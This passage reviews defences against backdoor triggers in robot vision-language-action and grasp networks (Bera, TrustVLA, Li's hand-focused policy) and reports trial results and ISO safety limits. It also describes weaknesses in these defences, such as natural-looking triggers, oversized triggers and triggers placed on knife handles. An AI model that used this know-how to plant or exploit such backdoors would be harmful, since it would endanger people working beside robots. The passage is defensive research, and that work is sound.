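The paper tested Bera on two models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, with four tasks, such as lifting a cube and pulling out a tissue. The main trigger was a checkerboard that covered 10% of the view. Each combination of model and task had 30 trials with the trigger and 30 without, which gives these totals:

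| Model | Attacker's movement, without → with Bera | Ordinary task completed, without → with Bera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 112 → 6 of 120 | 99 → 96 of 120 |
| DexGraspVLA | 112 → 10 of 120 | 105 → 103 of 120 |

A defense can stop the attacker's movement without getting the robot to complete the user's task. With Bera, DexGraspVLA completed the task in an average of 74% of triggered trials, compared with 34% for the best of six other methods, which hides random parts of the image. DexGraspVLA with Bera also failed about 14% of ordinary trials, so many of the failures in triggered trials may have little to do with the trigger.

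All three steps contributed. The paper combines success on ordinary tasks and resistance to the attack into one score. The complete method averaged 87.5. Choosing tokens by attention alone lowered the average to 57.5, and blanking out the suspicious tokens without repainting them lowered it to 68.3. The undefended DexGraspVLA scored about 47, because it did well on ordinary tasks but the trigger almost always worked.

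Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene, than against the checkerboard or a circular block. This is a concern for grasping because an attacker could choose an ordinary tool or container as the trigger. A defence that erases objects can also erase the one the robot is supposed to pick up.

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk by testing a suspicious region before repainting it. The method calculates an abnormality score from the model's internal uncertainty and uses attention only to suggest regions. It temporarily hides each suggested region and accepts it as a trigger only if the score returns to normal. If no small region passes, the system reports a problem instead of guessing.

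In simulation, this reduced the average success of one attack, BadVLA, from 100% to 7.0%. The robot, which had previously failed every triggered trial, completed its task in 84.0% to 97.6% of them, depending on the set of tasks. Compressing the images or adding noise to them did nothing to stop the attack. However, Fu and colleagues limit the search to about 6% of the image, so a trigger as large as Bera's checkerboard would not fit. They also don't promise recovery when the trigger is inseparable from an object in the task, or when the attacker has designed it to evade the method.

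Neither method transfers directly to the convolutional networks in the SEMBA experiments, most of which have no attention weights to inspect. A simple substitute would be to hide and repaint the area around the best grasp and run the network again, but it would need some sign that the area was abnormal other than a change in the best grasp. Repainting would erase the object, so the best grasp would move in a clean image too.

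### Lowering the scores around a person's hand

Li's dissertation takes a narrower approach, the Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy, which works with grasp quality maps. It makes the robot less likely to choose anything right beside a person's hand. It doesn't try to recognise a trigger, so it applies whether the object has a high score because of a backdoor or for ordinary reasons.

The policy relies on the effect mentioned earlier, in which something with a high grasp score lowers the scores of objects next to it. Li and others had noticed this between ordinary objects. It begins at a gap of about 0.5 to 1 centimetre, and the lower score can drop almost to zero when the two touch. Li turns the hand into the high-scoring object:

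1. Before the robot starts work, a program computes a coloured pattern that the grasp network scores highly. It does this by pasting the pattern into training images at random sizes and positions and adjusting it to raise the score.
2. While the robot works, a separate network finds the hand in each camera image and produces a mask of its outline.
3. The software overlays the pattern on the hand in the image, so the person doesn't have to wear anything. It then slightly adjusts the pattern to suit the hand's current shape.
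4. The grasp network processes the altered image. The hand gets a high score, and the scores of objects next to it fall.
5. The software sets every score inside the hand's outline to zero and chooses the highest score that remains.

Suppose a trigger next to a hand scores 0.95 and a sponge across the table scores 0.7. With the pattern in place, the trigger's score might fall to 0.4. The software then excludes the hand's own score, and the robot takes the sponge. If the trigger's score fell only to 0.75, the robot would still reach for it. Li found that most failures happened this way, with the trigger's score falling but remaining the highest. The policy also needs a good alternative, because if the trigger is the only object on the table, even a very low score can be the highest one left.

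#### How often the robot made a safe choice

In the main tests, a person moved a hand to within half a centimetre of the object with the highest score, and a second object lay farther away. Li counted a choice as safe if the best grasp was on neither the hand nor the object beside it. Each of ten pairs of objects was tested ten times, so every figure in the table is out of 100. In the trigger tests, the object beside the hand carried the blue trigger that SEMBA had produced from OCID.

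| Method | Safe choices, ordinary objects | Safe choices, SEMBA trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 13 | 12 |
| Hand's score set to zero | 15 | 13 |
| Hand mask widened by 10 pixels and set to zero | 40 | Not reported |
| Hand mask widened by 15 pixels, with a weaker reduction farther out | 58 | Not reported |
| Full policy | 88 and 89 in two tests | 90 |

The improvement is far too large to be chance. The trigger result is harder to interpret because the dissertation doesn't state whether the network in this test was poisoned. A clean network might treat the blue trigger as another object, which would explain why the results in the two columns are so similar. A poisoned network might give the trigger a much higher score that is harder to suppress. Repeating the test with both a clean and a poisoned network would show whether poisoning changes the result.

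The comparison with simple masking also depends on the mask's width. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a distance of half a metre, as in the earlier example, a 10-pixel mask extends about 8 millimetres from the hand. If the object is 5 millimetres away from the hand, the mask covers only its nearest 3 millimetres and misses most of the places to grasp it. Li's camera may have had a different scale, but a mask this narrow was unlikely to cover a whole object. Li avoided wider masks because they would take away too much of the robot's workspace, though some owners might accept that loss.

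Distance matters a great deal for the full policy. In a further test with 39 ordinary objects and five trials for each, the share of safe choices rose as the hand came closer:

| Gap between hand and object | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 2 cm | 17.4% |
| 1 cm | 47.6% |
| 0.5 cm | 81.0% |
| Contact | 93.3% |

A gap of 2 centimetres between the fingers and the object may be unsafe. If the gripper opens to 8 centimetres around an object 4 centimetres wide, each jaw comes down about 2 centimetres from the object's edge, where the fingers are. The policy rarely redirected the robot at that distance.

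#### Collisions with real hands

Li also had the arm carry out its grasps, using ordinary objects. In moderately cluttered scenes, the arm collided with the hand in 62 of 100 grasps without protection, 58 with the hand's score set to zero and 16 with the full policy. In denser clutter, with more than one hand in the scene, the collision rate was 50.7% with the widened mask, 36.7% with the gradual reduction and 13.3% with the full policy. The arm approached slowly from a safe height, and the researchers pressed an emergency stop when the policy failed.

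The policy hardly affected ordinary grasping. The arm succeeded in 122 of 150 attempts with no hands present and in 120 of 150 with hands in the scene. It could also respond to movement. In 150 trials, a person reached towards the target while the arm was approaching it, withdrew, and then reached in again. In 84% of them, the arm turned away both times and returned in between. But processing one image took about 0.076 seconds, and a hand moving at one metre per second travels almost 8 centimetres in that time.

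Five robotics researchers worked beside the arm and rated how safe they felt, averaging 4.8 out of 5 with the policy and 1.6 without it. Such a small group of specialists can't show how other workers would respond, and how safe people feel is a poor measure of the collision rate.

#### What the policy leaves unprotected

The policy acts only near a hand that the software has detected. A trigger on a knife's handle could make a robot grip the knife there and then hold out the blade. The policy would not stop this, because there may be no hand nearby when the robot picks up the knife. If the detector misses a gloved or partly hidden hand, the policy does not protect that hand.

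The policy also leaves the backdoor in place, so the trigger works again once the hand moves away. Li acknowledges that the policy addresses the attack only in colour images, although SEMBA can also use depth. Xie and colleagues have since designed a version for both colour and depth. Grasp networks tend to react more strongly to changes in depth, so their method gives the colour adjustments more weight and limits the depth adjustments according to how noisy the camera is at that distance. Their depth patterns could help the hand compete better with a trigger that uses both channels, but this would need to be tested against such a trigger.

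### Safeguards that don't depend on the grasp network

Li's policy relies on scores from the network that may contain the backdoor. Robot safety standards already describe several more independent safeguards, which would protect a person even if the network scored the trigger 0.99 every time. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people.

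One option is speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the arm before a person gets too close. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v(r + s) + ur + b + m,

where v is the person's speed, u is the robot's speed towards the person, r is the time the system needs to react, s is the time the arm needs to stop, b is how far the arm travels while braking, and m is a margin for measurement error and for a hand reaching past the sensor. The usual assumption for v is 1.6 metres per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in 0.3, the person's movement alone accounts for 64 centimetres.

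A protective stop at this distance works no matter which object the network has chosen. But it would also prevent the shared work Li has in mind, in which a person and a robot clear the same table with hands and gripper close together. Li's policy is meant to keep the robot working in this situation, where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone.

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. ISO/TS 15066 limits the force of clamping a hand or finger to 140 newtons and sets separate limits on pressure, which for the hand are roughly 200 to 300 newtons per square centimetre. The pressure limits matter because a small force can injure someone if it acts on a small area. A force of 20 newtons produces 10 newtons per square centimetre through 2 square centimetres of padded jaw, but 2,000 through one square millimetre of a knife edge. Force limits could therefore prevent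 many crushed fingers after a triggered grasp, but they can't make it safe to push a blade towards someone.

With a separate hand detector, the software could also reject grasps that would bring the open jaws too close to a hand, for example within 5 centimetres. It would check this before the arm moves, then try the next grasp on the list, or wait if none was left. This is close to the wide mask that Li rejected, and it has the same drawback of reducing the usable workspace. Unlike Li's policy, it doesn't depend on the trigger's score falling below that of another object. An attacker would have to defeat the hand detector as well as the grasp network.

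Such a detector would probably be a neural network too, with errors of its own. A robot's safety functions typically must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A vision program on an ordinary workstation is unlikely to qualify, so it should supplement certified force limits and stops, not replace them. The same applies to Li's policy, under which the arm still hit a hand in roughly one in seven grasps.

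A trigger on a tool needs a different check, because distance and force limits don't depend on where the robot is holding the tool. A second network that labels parts of objects, trained on different data, could reject a grasp that would leave the blade pointing towards the person. Ainetter and Fraundorfer's network, which was trained to label every pixel, suggests that this is feasible, though it recognised whole objects rather than blades and handles. For future work, Li proposes combining the hand policy with safety-oriented motion planning. Testing that combination against triggered grasps would require a poisoned network and, for the most dangerous cases, a dummy hand that measures force.
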